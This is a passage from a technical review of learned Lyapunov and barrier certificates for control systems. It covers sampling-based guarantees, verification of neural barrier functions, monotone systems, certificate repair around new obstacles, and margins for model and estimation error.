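In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues prove that the share of new trajectories that violate the certificate's conditions is at most roughly k/n, where k is the number of trainable parameters and n is the number of training trajectories. All the training trajectories must meet the conditions with a margin, and the bound loosens as this margin shrinks. Unlike the scenario formula, the bound still applies when all layers of a network are trained, as long as the activation functions are smooth. But it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so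 for neural networks they measured the share of violations on separate trajectories.

Their main test used a simulated four-legged robot that recovers from a random push under a hand-tuned controller. They learned a discrete-time Lyapunov function because foot contacts make the velocities jump. A trajectory failed if it violated the decrease condition at any of 199 steps. After training on 50,000 trajectories, they tested on 10,000 more, and the median upper limit on the share of failing trajectories was 1.11%, with 99% confidence. When they instead held back a tenth of the 50,000 for testing, the median limit was 1.99%.

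Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, calculate a bound from the training trajectories alone. The bound depends on a compression set, a subset of the trajectories from which the same algorithm would produce the same network. The other trajectories did not affect the result, so they serve as a test. The bound is smaller when the compression set is smaller. The method does not require the training to be convex.

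To keep the compression set small, the algorithm normally follows the gradient of the worst trajectory already in it. It adds another trajectory only if that trajectory's loss is at least as large and its gradient points the opposite way. If some trajectories still violate the conditions at the end, the algorithm removes the set from the data and trains again, but the removed trajectories still count towards the set's final size.

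The table compares these bounds with those from a simpler method that checks directly, without a certificate, whether each recorded trajectory is safe or reaches its goal. Both methods used 1,000 trajectories with δ = 10⁻⁵, and the figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Claim | State variables | Bound with certificate | Time | Bound from direct check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches goal | 2 | 2.6% | 4.4 h | 1.1% | 2.5 s |
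| Stays safe | 2 | 4.4% | 2.1 h | 1.1% | 6.0 s |
| Reaches goal safely | 2 | 3.5% | 4.1 h | 1.1% | 6.0 s |
| Stays safe | 8 | 1.9% | 0.3 s | 1.1% | 2.3 s |
| Stays safe, from a partly unsafe starting set | 2 | 38.7% | 9.0 h | 3.8% | 4.4 s |

The direct check gave a lower bound than the certificate did in every row. In the last row, only about 1.3% of new trajectories were unsafe. The certificate's bound was far higher because the algorithm removed many trajectories, including some that were safe. Learning a certificate this way is a poor choice for anyone who only wants to know how often the system fails. Rickard and colleagues argue that the certificate is useful in itself, and they hope to use it to design controllers.

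The certificate must also have the right sign at every starting state and every unsafe state. Rickard and colleagues check this on a dense grid and treat the result as exact, so the bound does not cover a wrong sign between grid points.

Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with an earlier one that uses samples and slope limits to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that every trajectory is safe. For a two-variable motor model, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples for 99% confidence. With 1,000 trajectories, their method guaranteed with the same confidence that at most 1% of trajectories are unsafe. For a four-variable system, even 10¹⁹ samples would have given the earlier method almost no confidence.

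In continuous time, a trajectory can break a condition between two recorded states. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) rules this out by requiring the condition to hold with a margin at the recorded states. If the speed never exceeds F and the recordings are at most τ apart, the state moves at most τF between them. The rate of change ∇B · f of the barrier function B can vary by at most GL + FH per unit of distance, where G is the largest size of ∇B, and L and H limit the slopes of f and ∇B. A margin of τF(GL + FH) is therefore enough. If all four limits are 1 and the recordings are 0.01 apart, the margin is 0.02. These limits are hard to obtain without equations for the system.

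### When a small violating set is harmless

A violating set can be tiny and still affect every run. Suppose the state has six variables, each between −1 and 1, and the decrease condition fails in a cube of half-width 0.3 around the target. The cube fills 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, of the state space, so the first guarantee holds with ε = 0.001, even though every trajectory that reaches the target has to enter the cube.

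Dawson, Qin and colleagues and Chang and Gao, whose robot controllers had scattered violations, relied on a theorem about "almost Lyapunov" functions. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove it for the states where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. V must fall faster than aV there, except in some bad regions. The theorem adds three requirements:

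- The system has no resting point between the two levels.
- V never rises as fast as ac₁.
- The volume of each separate bad region is below a threshold.

Then trajectories that start with V slightly below c₂ never cross c₂ and end up with V at most slightly above c₁. The theorem limits the size of each bad region but not how many there are.

The proof limits how long a trajectory can stay in a bad region. Because dV/dt has a limited slope, any state where V rises is surrounded by a ball of some radius γ that is also in the bad region. As the state moves, this ball sweeps out a tube inside the region. The system also has a minimum speed, so the tube soon fills a small region and the trajectory has to leave. The threshold is low enough that V falls overall during each crossing.

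The ban on resting points is essential, because a trajectory can stop at a resting point however small the bad region around it. The system with the narrow band breaks this requirement. In a system with one state variable, the theorem cannot apply if V = x² rises anywhere, because the state would have to move outwards in some places and inwards in others, with a resting point in between.

In the paper's example, a two-variable system with V = ‖x‖² spirals towards the target, except for a disturbance in a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0). The disc's area of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ is below the threshold of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁴, so the theorem applies. V rises only within about 0.0001 of the disc's center, and in the rest of the disc it falls, but too slowly.

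The threshold, which Liu and colleagues call rather conservative, is proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of state variables. With the example's γ of 0.0021, this factor would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in six variables, making the threshold far too small to establish by sampling. The theorem also requires limits on the slopes of the dynamics and of ∇V, which a sampling bound does not provide. *On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs* (Liu and Liberzon, 2019) extends the idea to systems with external inputs by limiting how long trajectories can spend in a bad region.

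*Learning Stability Certificates from Data* uses a different argument to support a claim about the whole region. Its theorem assumes incremental stability, which here means that trajectories that start close together stay close. If the starting states of failing trajectories have a small enough total volume, every starting state is close to one whose trajectory meets the conditions. V then falls at nearly the same rate along both trajectories, so the decrease condition holds everywhere in a slightly smaller region, except in a ball around the target.

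With p state variables, shrinking this ball to radius ζ takes on the order of k/ζ²ᵖ trajectories. For ζ = 0.1, the factor 1/ζ²ᵖ is 10⁴ in two variables and 10¹² in six. Boffi, Tu and colleagues consider such exponential growth unavoidable without more structure. Incremental stability is also a strong assumption. It requires all trajectories to approach one another, and because resting at the target is a trajectory, it already implies that they all converge to the target.

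### Which samples count

All these bounds assume independent samples. The states along one trajectory depend on one another, so 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps count as 1,000 samples, not 100,000. Test samples also can't support a bound once they influence training. If engineers retrain after a failed test and test again with new samples, the chance of a false guarantee can reach as much as 10δ after ten attempts.

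The sampled starting states must also be distributed like those in use. If some starting states are up to c times as likely in use as they were in the data, the failure rate can be up to cε. For example, a bound of 0.1% over a whole starting set allows a failure rate of 1% if the system always starts in one tenth of it. The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of runs. With ε = 0.001 per run, it can reach 63% over 1,000 independent runs.

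Changing the controller raises a harder problem, because the controller affects which states the system visits. Suppose engineers record trajectories under one controller, learn V from them and then use V to filter that controller's actions. The filtered system follows different trajectories, so the original bound no longer applies. This undermines the main argument for learning a certificate instead of checking trajectories directly, which is that V can be used to design a controller. A bound on the share of bad states has the same weakness, because dV/dt also depends on the controller. The engineers would need new samples from the system with the filter running.

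A learned V may still be useful after such a change. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues learned V from 1,000 trajectories of a damped pendulum and used it in an adaptive controller. In simulation, the controller brought the pendulum to its target despite unknown disturbances, even when they were made ten times as strong. Without adaptation, the disturbances drove the pendulum far from the target.

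## Barrier functions for learned controllers

Many learned controllers are not meant to settle at a fixed state. Barrier functions prove that such a controller stays safe, for example that a car moving through traffic never hits anything. Their conditions are easier to verify than the Lyapunov conditions, but training needs extra information about which states are safe.

A barrier function h must be at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. Training determines its sign elsewhere, and so where the boundary of the safe set h ≤ 0 lies. In continuous time, by Nagumo's theorem, the rate condition only has to hold on this boundary. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the condition there only requires the motion not to point outwards. The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues relies on this. In discrete time, the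 state can jump over the boundary, so the condition has to hold throughout the safe set. A filter that corrects a controller's actions also uses the condition inside the set, so that it can intervene gradually.

### Valid barriers with tiny safe sets

If training penalizes only the wrong sign at unsafe states and violations of the rate condition, it can produce a valid but useless function. For example, in the linear pendulum loop from the first section, V falls at a rate equal to its own value, so h = V meets the rate condition with γ = 1. This h is also positive at every unsafe state, provided the target is not one of them, but its safe set contains only the target.

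In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, Serlin and colleagues (2023) add a small constant to such a function, which leaves the safe set empty, and write that the loss stays at zero. But the rate condition fails right next to the target, where h is positive but cannot decrease, though samples can easily miss this region. For example, if h = V + 0.001 and γ = 0.5, all 1,000 random samples from the box from −1 to 1 miss it about 40% of the time.

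The usual remedy is to add a penalty on positive values of h at states labelled safe, which requires a source of labels. According to So and colleagues, some earlier methods used only the starting states, others simulated a controller for a fixed number of steps, and others assumed that the labels were available. Directly rewarding a larger safe set requires no labels, but the reward term never reaches zero, even for the best possible barrier, so training can enlarge the set by violating the barrier conditions.

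### A car that is too fast to stop

Some collision-free states should not be labeled safe, because a collision is already unavoidable. In the BarrierNet example, a car is at distance d from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most 4 m/s². At 5 m/s, it needs 25/8, or about 3.1 meters, to stop. If it is only 2 meters away, it will hit the wall at 3 m/s even with full braking.

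No barrier function can classify this state as safe. If h were at most zero there, it would have to become positive by the time the car hits the wall, which the rate condition does not allow. Training on such labels can only reduce one violation by increasing another. As So and colleagues show, the learned safe set then includes states that cannot be kept safe, and the rate condition fails there.

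The car can still stop in time exactly when d ≥ v²/8. In 40% of the states with a distance of up to 10 meters and a speed of up to 10 m/s, the car has not collided yet but can no longer avoid a collision.

In practice, it is easy to mislabel unsafe states as safe. The cart-pole benchmark in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) requires the cart to stay within 2 meters of the center and allows speeds of up to 3 m/s. At that speed the cart needs about half a meter to stop, so if it is moving outward near the limit, it cannot stop in time. The training seems to start by labelling every state within the limits as safe, including these. It then gradually increases the weight of the rate condition, which can override the wrong labels.

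A simple formula can avoid the lost states but may also exclude many states from which the car can stop. For example, So and colleagues examine a rule equivalent to v ≤ αd, where v is the car's speed towards the wall and d is its distance from the wall. If the distance is unlimited, no positive α is valid, because at high enough speeds the rule requires harder braking than the car can deliver. Only α = 0 works, and it forbids any movement towards the wall. For distances of up to 10 meters, α can be as large as 0.63, but the rule then certifies only 53% of the states from which the car can stop.

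### Labels from an existing controller

Simulating a controller shows which states it can keep safe. Let ℓ(x) be a function that is positive exactly at the unsafe states, such as −d for the car. For a given controller, So and colleagues define h(x) as the largest value that ℓ ever reaches when the system starts at x. This function is the controller's value function, and it is at most zero exactly at the states from which the controller keeps the system safe forever.

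For a car that always brakes fully, the distance left when it stops is d − v²/8, so the barrier function h = v²/8 − d describes the true safe set exactly. If the controller brakes at only 2 m/s², then h = v²/4 − d, and its safe set covers 71% of the true one.

Such an h is a barrier function for any controller, except at points where it has no gradient. As the system moves along a trajectory, fewer future states remain, so the worst value among them cannot rise. Inside the safe set, −γh is at least zero, so the rate condition holds for every positive γ.

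A filter built on h keeps at least the original controller's safe set safe while letting another controller act freely inside it. The filter may also keep the system safe from states where the original controller would fail. Where h is positive, the filter requires h to decrease, which makes the weakly braking car brake harder than 2 m/s². This lets So and colleagues improve the barrier in rounds, each time treating the filtered controller as the new controller and learning its value function. On a system like the car, two rounds recovered nearly the whole true safe set.

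Learning h means training the network so that its output at the start of a recorded run matches the larger of the highest ℓ during the run and its own output at the final state. Any sufficiently large constant also satisfies this rule. To avoid that solution, So and colleagues discount the future at first and gradually remove the discount. A discounted value function does not satisfy the barrier condition, so the result depends on how well the last stage of training works.

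In tests on simulated systems, including an F-16 jet with 16 state variables, the method produced much larger safe sets than earlier neural methods. The network only approximates the value function, so the barrier's sign and rate conditions still need checking.

Reachability analysis avoids depending on one controller by computing, usually on a grid, the set of states from which at least one controller can keep the system safe forever. The result is itself a barrier function, which makes training a network unnecessary. However, So and colleagues consider the computation impractical beyond about five state variables.

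### Labels from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the unsafe set. Tailgating is dangerous, for example, but how close is too close depends on the situation. A human driver can still demonstrate safe driving. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn a barrier from demonstrations of safe behavior for a system with known dynamics.

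Safe demonstrations contain no unsafe examples, so the method has to create some. Robey and colleagues build a region around the demonstrated states and label sampled states around its edge as unsafe. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, instead label the demonstrated states at the edge of the data as unsafe. They also allow for bounded errors in the models of the dynamics and the sensors, and they test the method on simulated driving from camera images. Both methods guarantee safety if the data are dense enough and the relevant functions have limited slopes. As with the grids described earlier, the data required grow quickly with the number of state variables.

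These labels mark unfamiliar states as unsafe, although the expert may have had no reason to visit them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) also uses a reference controller that performs the task but ignores safety. A state is probably unsafe if the reference controller would pass through it and the expert goes around it.

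Their procedure simulates the reference controller with a filter based on the current labels. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the states in these runs from those the expert visited. The classifier labels new simulated runs, which are used to train a new barrier function, and the cycle repeats. Yang and Sibai cite a proof that an ideal version of this method marks as unsafe exactly the states from which no controller can avoid failure. It would therefore mark states where the car is going too fast to stop before the wall, even though nobody had specified the wall.

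In tests on four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor, the learned barriers outperformed those from two earlier methods and did about as well as barriers trained with correct labels. But the "experts" were filters based on known barrier functions, so they departed from the reference controller only for safety. A human expert might always pass an obstacle on the left out of habit. The method would then label states on the right as unsafe, which would shrink the safe set unnecessarily.

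### Building in the sign on the unsafe set

Whatever the source of the labels, the network can still get the sign wrong at some unsafe states. *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2022) prevents this through its architecture. With ℓ as above, a simple version is

h(x) = ℓ(x) + (N(x) − N(xₑ))²

where N is an ordinary network and xₑ is a state that the user knows to be safe. With the opposite sign convention, this amounts to subtracting a non-negative network output from the distance to the obstacle. The square is never negative, so h is positive wherever ℓ is, for any weights. Training can shrink the safe set but cannot add an unsafe state to it. The square is zero at xₑ, so that state always remains in the set.

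For the car, N(x) = v/√8 with a parked car as xₑ gives h = v²/8 − d, the correct barrier. If N is constant, the formula gives h = −d, which also has the right sign at every unsafe state. But then h rises at rate v as the car reaches the wall, and braking cannot change that rate at that instant. The rate condition still needs checking because it depends on the dynamics and the brakes, which the formula does not include. The sign at the starting states also needs checking, because the square may put some of them outside the safe set.

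The smooth barrier of Liu and Fitzsimmons, which combines several limits into one function, has the same one-sided property. It is never lower than the largest of the n limits and exceeds it by at most log(n)/τ, which is about 0.36 for five limits and τ = 4.5. On one of their examples, this barrier passed verification immediately. On another, its sign was correct from the start, but it still needed the cuts described earlier.

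### Checking the boundary exactly

Trained barriers often fail verification. Half of the problems in the safety-certificate benchmark of Ladner and colleagues had counterexamples, though half of its networks had been pre-trained but not fine-tuned.

In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) check only the linear regions of the ReLU network that the boundary passes through, because only the boundary matters in continuous time. The algorithm picks one starting state and one unsafe state and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a piece of the boundary. It then follows the boundary from region to region, using a solver to check that ∇h · f is never positive on the boundary in each one.

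Corners need care, because the boundary has no single direction there. Take h = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, whose safe set is a diamond, with the closed loop from the verification section:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.5x₂
x₂′ = −0.5x₁ − x₂

At the corner (1, 0), the velocity is (−1, −0.5). The gradients in the two neighboring regions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their dot products with the velocity are −1.5 and −0.5. Ren and colleagues prove that checking each region separately is necessary and sufficient. An earlier exact method also examined every combination of regions that meet, and ten regions sharing a point have 1,023 combinations.

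The method verified or refuted all 24 barriers tested, finding counterexamples to several, on systems with two to six state variables. The earlier method verified only five. The smallest two-variable network took 4 seconds. With six variables, a network with one layer of 20 units took 5.5 hours to verify, and one with two layers of 12 took 8.6 hours to refute. The method follows one connected piece of the boundary, so it certifies the part of the safe set that contains the starting states. For nonlinear systems, the proof relies on dReal, whose tolerance could leave a case undecided.

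### Linear bounds for smooth barriers

Vertovec and colleagues verify barrier networks that use tanh units, whose gradient changes continuously. They propagate linear bounds through the gradient calculation and combine them with linear bounds on the dynamics. Their program divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. For each piece inside the limits, it tries to prove either that h is positive throughout or that some input within the actuator limits satisfies the rate condition. If it can prove neither, it splits the piece along its longest edge.

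The program certified every barrier on six benchmarks with two to four state variables. Two networks with two layers of 64 units took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal needed 635 and 1,820 seconds for the same networks. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The difficulty of the system affected the running time more than the size of the network did. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and three million pieces, although its network had only two layers of 64 units.

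### Certification through monotonicity

Much larger systems become tractable if they are monotone. In one example from *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, published in November 2026, the state lists the traffic density on 1,000 stretches of a freeway, and adding cars now never leads to fewer cars later. A state is unsafe if any density exceeds 40, so adding cars never makes an unsafe state safe.

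For such systems, the paper proves that if the system is safe, a monotone barrier function exists. The proof for a given barrier then needs only the corners of each cell. In its simplest form, with a threshold δ for the safe set, it works as follows:

- In a cell of starting states, h is largest at the top corner, so it must be at most δ there.
- In a cell of unsafe states, h is smallest at the bottom corner, so it must exceed δ there.
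- In every cell, including those of starting states, if h is at most δ at the bottom corner, it must also be at most δ at the state that follows the top corner.

The last check covers the whole cell because no state in the cell has a larger next state than the top corner does. A simulator can supply these next states, so the method needs no equations. When one step is not enough, the paper extends the check over several steps.

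The number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables, as long as the number of cells does not also grow. The freeway example took 542 seconds, and the oscillator network, with 13,659 state variables, took 787 seconds and 13,666 samples. On a family of population models, two other methods succeeded with two variables but did not converge within 12 hours with three. The new method took 10 seconds with 100 variables.

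We can infer little about robots from these sizes. An obstacle in the middle of a room does not fit the assumption about unsafe states, because a robot that has moved past it is safe again. The user must also know from physics that the system is monotone. Some of these problems are easy without a neural network. On the freeway, no run can exceed the densities of the run that starts with the highest densities and always has the highest inflow. If that run stays below the limit and later returns to densities no higher than its starting ones, the freeway is safe forever. The paper points out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which could widen the method's use.

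### When a new obstacle appears

All these proofs assume a fixed unsafe set. If someone parks a truck on a robot's route, the old barrier may be negative at the truck's position, and the controller may drive into the truck. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old controller and barrier wherever they still apply and replaces them only in a box around the obstacle.

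The repair has up to three stages:

1. Keep the controller and all but the last layer of an existing barrier network, and find new last-layer weights with a linear program. The program checks the conditions on a grid, with margins large enough to cover the states in between.
2. If no such weights exist, adjust the controller too, lowering the violations that remain in the linear program.
3. If that fails, train a new controller and barrier for the box alone.

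A final check covers trajectories that enter or leave the box. The barrier inequality has to hold across each crossing, where one barrier function replaces the other.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four benchmarks. The repair succeeded in all cases. The table gives the repair time in seconds for the first three obstacles, and the time for retraining everything after the first.

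| Benchmark | Retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first | Repair, second | Repair, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 | 83 | 86 |

In every benchmark, full retraining did not finish within its two-hour limit for the second and third obstacles. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times therefore matches the three cases in which retraining finished, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times. For the first obstacle, changing the last layer alone never worked, so every benchmark needed at least the second stage. Later repairs could reuse a controller and barrier that had already adapted to an obstacle, and most needed only the first stage.

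After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. On the mountain car and the pendulum, shrinking the box to 60% of its default size made the first two stages fail, and enlarging it to 140% required local retraining, which took 403 and 863 seconds.

The guarantee begins only when the repair is complete, so the robot needs another way to stay safe until then. The repair for the pendulum's first obstacle took more than 15 minutes. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables, and the perception system has to report the obstacle's full extent.

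The alternative is to leave the controller unchanged and correct its actions whenever it approaches the obstacle. On B1 with three obstacles, this took 573 seconds of computing over 200 runs, compared with 96 seconds for the repairs, and 97% of the runs succeeded, compared with 100% for the repairs. Correcting the actions takes more computing in total than the repairs after about 33 runs on B1 and about 146 on B2, so it uses less computing when the obstacle will soon be gone.

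## Carrying a certificate over to the physical system

A proof about a model covers a machine only if the machine moves almost as the model does. A real drone has worn propellers, motors that respond late and imperfect sensors, and few models include all of these. Building stability into a learned model doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting certificate still applies only to the model. The usual remedy is to make V fall faster on the model than stability requires, so that V still falls on the machine even with the worst possible model error.

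### A margin for model error

Let f be the true closed loop and f̂ the model of it. Suppose their velocities never differ by more than e, and the slope of V, ‖∇V‖, never exceeds L. Then

dV/dt = ∇V · f̂ + ∇V · (f − f̂) ≤ ∇V · f̂ + Le

So if V decreases faster than Le on the model, it also decreases on the physical system. The same argument works in discrete time, with e as the error in the predicted next state.

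For the linear pendulum loop from the first section, V = θ² + θω + ω² and the model gives dV/dt = −V. On the set V ≤ 1, which includes leans of up to 66 degrees, the slope of V is at most 2.45. If errors in the motor and friction models change the angular acceleration by up to 0.1, then Le = 0.245, so V falls wherever it lies between 0.245 and 1. The pendulum ends up in the set V ≤ 0.245, where it can still lean by up to 33 degrees.

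This bound is loose because it uses the steepest slope everywhere. The angle changes at rate ω by definition, so only the equation for ω′ can be wrong, and the error adds at most 0.1|θ + 2ω| to dV/dt. Since |θ + 2ω| is at most 2√V, we get dV/dt ≤ −V + 0.2√V. This is negative wherever V is above 0.04, which limits the remaining lean to at most 13 degrees.

A better calculation cannot reduce it to zero, because the decrease shrinks to zero near the target while the required margin stays the same. For example, if the acceleration is always 0.1 too high, the pendulum comes to rest at θ = 0.1, or 5.7 degrees, instead of at the target.

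The state can still converge to the target if the model error vanishes there. For example, if the model gets only the friction wrong, and the error is at most k|ω|, then dV/dt ≤ −V + 2.31kV, so V decays to zero when k is below 0.43.

Barrier functions avoid this difficulty if their boundary is not close to the target. The function h = V − 0.2 from the first section kept the pendulum within 29.6 degrees. With the acceleration error of 0.1, V still falls at a rate of at least 0.11 on the boundary of h, so the 29.6-degree limit still holds.

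### Error bounds from physics and from data

Engineers can sometimes calculate e from physical tolerances. Suppose a frictionless pendulum one meter long is 5% heavier than its controller assumes. The acceleration is then off by about 0.26 at a lean of 30 degrees and by zero at the target. Such a bound is reliable only for the effects the engineers included.

Data can reveal unexpected effects, but only at the sampled states. To cover the states in between, Zhou and colleagues assumed a known limit on how fast the true dynamics change, in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022). If the learned model's error is at most a at every sample, and every state and input lies within δ of a sample, then

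e ≤ a + (K + K̂)δ

where K and K̂ limit the slopes of the true dynamics and of the model.

For a vehicle following a path, the values were a = 0.007, K = 45, K̂ = 108 and δ = 0.0001, which give e = 0.0223. The slope of V was at most 4.43, so the required margin was 4.43 × 0.0223 ≈ 0.0988. The solver dReal checked for a decrease of at least 0.1, slightly more than the required margin.

Covering the two state variables and the full input range at such a small spacing δ takes at least 4.8 trillion samples, by a simple volume count. Covering only the states, under one fixed controller, takes at least 64 million. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million for an oscillator with two variables and no input.

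The slope limit K is the weakest part of the argument, because samples cannot establish it. In the earlier example with a narrow band around 0.55, sampling on a grid with spacing 0.1 gives an estimated slope of 1, while the true slope reaches about 170. For the vehicle, Zhou and colleagues calculated K from the true equations, which the method otherwise treats as unknown.

They also assume that the linearized dynamics at the target are known. A standard linear controller and its quadratic Lyapunov function then cover the ball around the target that dReal leaves out. All three test systems were simulations with two state variables. The certified regions were comparable to those computed from the true equations and larger than those of the linear controller.

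### Known terms with unknown coefficients

The August 2026 method of Hu and colleagues needs far less data because they assume more about the equations. The user lists every term that could appear in the dynamics, such as x₁x₂ or sin x₁, and only the coefficients are unknown. If the measurements are exact and the samples are varied enough, a linear calculation recovers the coefficients exactly. The method then trains a controller and V on the recovered equations.

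One of their examples is an iron ball that an electromagnet holds 7 millimeters away. The state consists of the magnetic flux, the air gap and the ball's momentum, and the list has six terms. Fifty noise-free samples from a simulation were enough to identify the model. The network's output layer keeps the voltage within 2 volts of its resting value, so the proof accounts for the actuator limit. dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions on a box of states in which the gap varies by up to 1.5 millimeters either way, excluding a small neighborhood of the target.

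The quadratic argument from the verification section covers that ball, because it works up to a radius of 0.0617 in rescaled units and the ball's radius is 0.04. But it depends on an upper bound on the curvature of the dynamics, which Hu and colleagues estimate from samples. If the true maximum were more than 54% above the highest sampled value, the argument would no longer cover the whole ball. Dense sampling makes that unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

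A real magnet could violate the assumption about the list, for example if its core saturates. With 50 samples and only six terms, a missing term would usually show up as a poor fit if its effect is large enough at the sampled states.

A second version of the method allows for noise in the measured velocities. It requires V to fall for every set of coefficients consistent with the data and a known noise limit. Hu and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, with 50 samples and errors of up to 0.01 in each velocity. More samples made the certificate harder to obtain, although the method still succeeded with 1,000. Averaging does not protect against this noise, because the limit allows the same error in every sample.

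They treat data collection as the only step that involves the physical system. The deployed controller also has to handle sensor noise and disturbances, and their conditions include neither.

### Conformal robustness

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, replace the slope limit with a statistical bound. They record runs of the true system and note the model's largest error in each. For a 95% guarantee from 19 runs, the bound q is the highest of the 19 errors. If a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely, the chance that its largest error exceeds q is at most one in 20. Hsu and Tsukamoto then add ‖∇V‖q to the decrease condition, or the corresponding term to a barrier condition, and call the result conformal robustness.

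They tested four simulated systems:

| System | Claim | Duration | q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Convergence | 5 s | 0.196 | 90% |
| Car following another | Safe distance | 5 s | 0.102 | 95% |
| Car passing an obstacle | No collision | 10 s | 0.554 | 90% |
| Cart-pole | Convergence | 5 s | 0.144 | 95% |

In each case, the controller with the margin stayed within the required limits in the simulated runs, and a controller without it did not. For example, the second car hit the obstacle without the margin.

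The stated probability is an average over possible sets of recorded runs. With 19 runs, the resulting q has a 13.5% chance of covering less than 90% of new runs. More runs reduce this risk. The method also assumes noise-free measurements of the true velocities.

A change of controller can break exchangeability, as with the sampling bounds described earlier, and here q itself helps determine the controller. Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest giving more weight to recorded runs that resemble the new one. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how different the runs are.

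A constant q can also make the stricter condition impossible to satisfy near the target. Where the torque has no effect on dV/dt, the model's dynamics alone must decrease V by more than the margin. With the true parameters of their pendulum and q = 0.196, no torque satisfies the condition at such states if the lean is less than about 9 degrees. Their theorem gives exponential convergence only if a suitable torque exists at every state, so it does not cover this pendulum near the upright position.

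In the last two examples, the barrier function and V come from neural networks trained with penalties, so the conditions can also fail between samples. Hsu and Tsukamoto show how a second set of runs can bound these violations, but the resulting guarantee is weaker and has an additional probability of failing.

### Certificates that allow for disturbances

Robust certificates include the disturbance in the condition that the verifier checks. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, published in July 2026, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami let the disturbance limit ε(x) vary with the state. If the matrix G describes how the disturbance enters the dynamics, they require

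∇V · f + ‖Gᵀ∇V‖ε(x) ≤ −w(x)

outside a small ball around the target, where w is positive away from the target. A limit that varies with the state can be small where the model is accurate. If the model error vanishes at the target and has a limited slope, for instance, ε(x) can be a multiple of the distance to the target. The multiple also depends on how sharply the controller reacts, which their network architecture limits.

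The pendulum was subject to an oscillating torque of up to 0.1 newton meters and to friction that the model left out. The certified forward invariant set covered 72% to 75% of the state box, compared with 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues and 23% for a linear controller. The certificate guarantees only that the pendulum ends up near the target, because the check leaves out a ball of radius 0.3 around it.

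The limits on the network's slope also give limits on its higher derivatives, which tighten the bounds on each piece of the region. With a two-layer network for V, checking the decrease condition took under a second for the pendulum, 13 seconds for a cart-pole, 8.4 minutes for a planar quadrotor with six variables and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight. dReal had not finished the last three after 4, 6 and 12 hours, respectively. The program can accept violations up to a chosen tolerance, so V is guaranteed to decrease only where w(x) exceeds this tolerance.

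Wei and colleagues' method does not supply the bound on the model error, and they stress that the guarantee is only as strong as that bound. A hard bound gives a proof, while one that holds with 95% confidence gives a guarantee with the same confidence.

Other robust certificates bound the effect of a disturbance on performance. A dissipativity certificate is a function V that can rise only as fast as a chosen formula allows, for example

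dV/dt ≤ c‖d‖² − ‖y‖²

where d is the disturbance and y is an error that should stay small. If V is never negative, adding this up over time shows that the total of ‖y‖² is at most c times the total of ‖d‖², plus the starting value of V. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and such a certificate on counterexamples, then verify them with α,β-CROWN. In numerical experiments, their certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a linear matrix inequality method that they derived for comparison.

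### Estimated and outdated states

A controller acts on an estimate of the state, and a small error in the estimate can matter more than the model error. Suppose the estimated angle and velocity of the one-meter pendulum are each off by up to 0.02, which for the angle is just over one degree. The controller then cancels gravity at the wrong angle, which changes the acceleration by up to 0.196, and its other terms add 0.04. By the earlier calculation, a total error of about 0.24 guarantees only that the final lean is at most about 31 degrees.

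The observer of Bae and colleagues has a bound on this error. Their certificate V compares two runs of the observer and satisfies V ≥ ε‖z₁ − z₂‖², where z₁ and z₂ are the two estimates. V decays at rate α, but a difference between the two runs' sensor readings can add up to ρ times the squared difference to V's rate of change. Once the initial error has faded, the estimation error is at most √(ρ/(εα)) times the sensor error. For example, with ε = 0.5, α = 2 and ρ = 4, a sensor error of 0.01 gives an estimation error of at most 0.02. This bound applies to the learned model, so model error adds to it.

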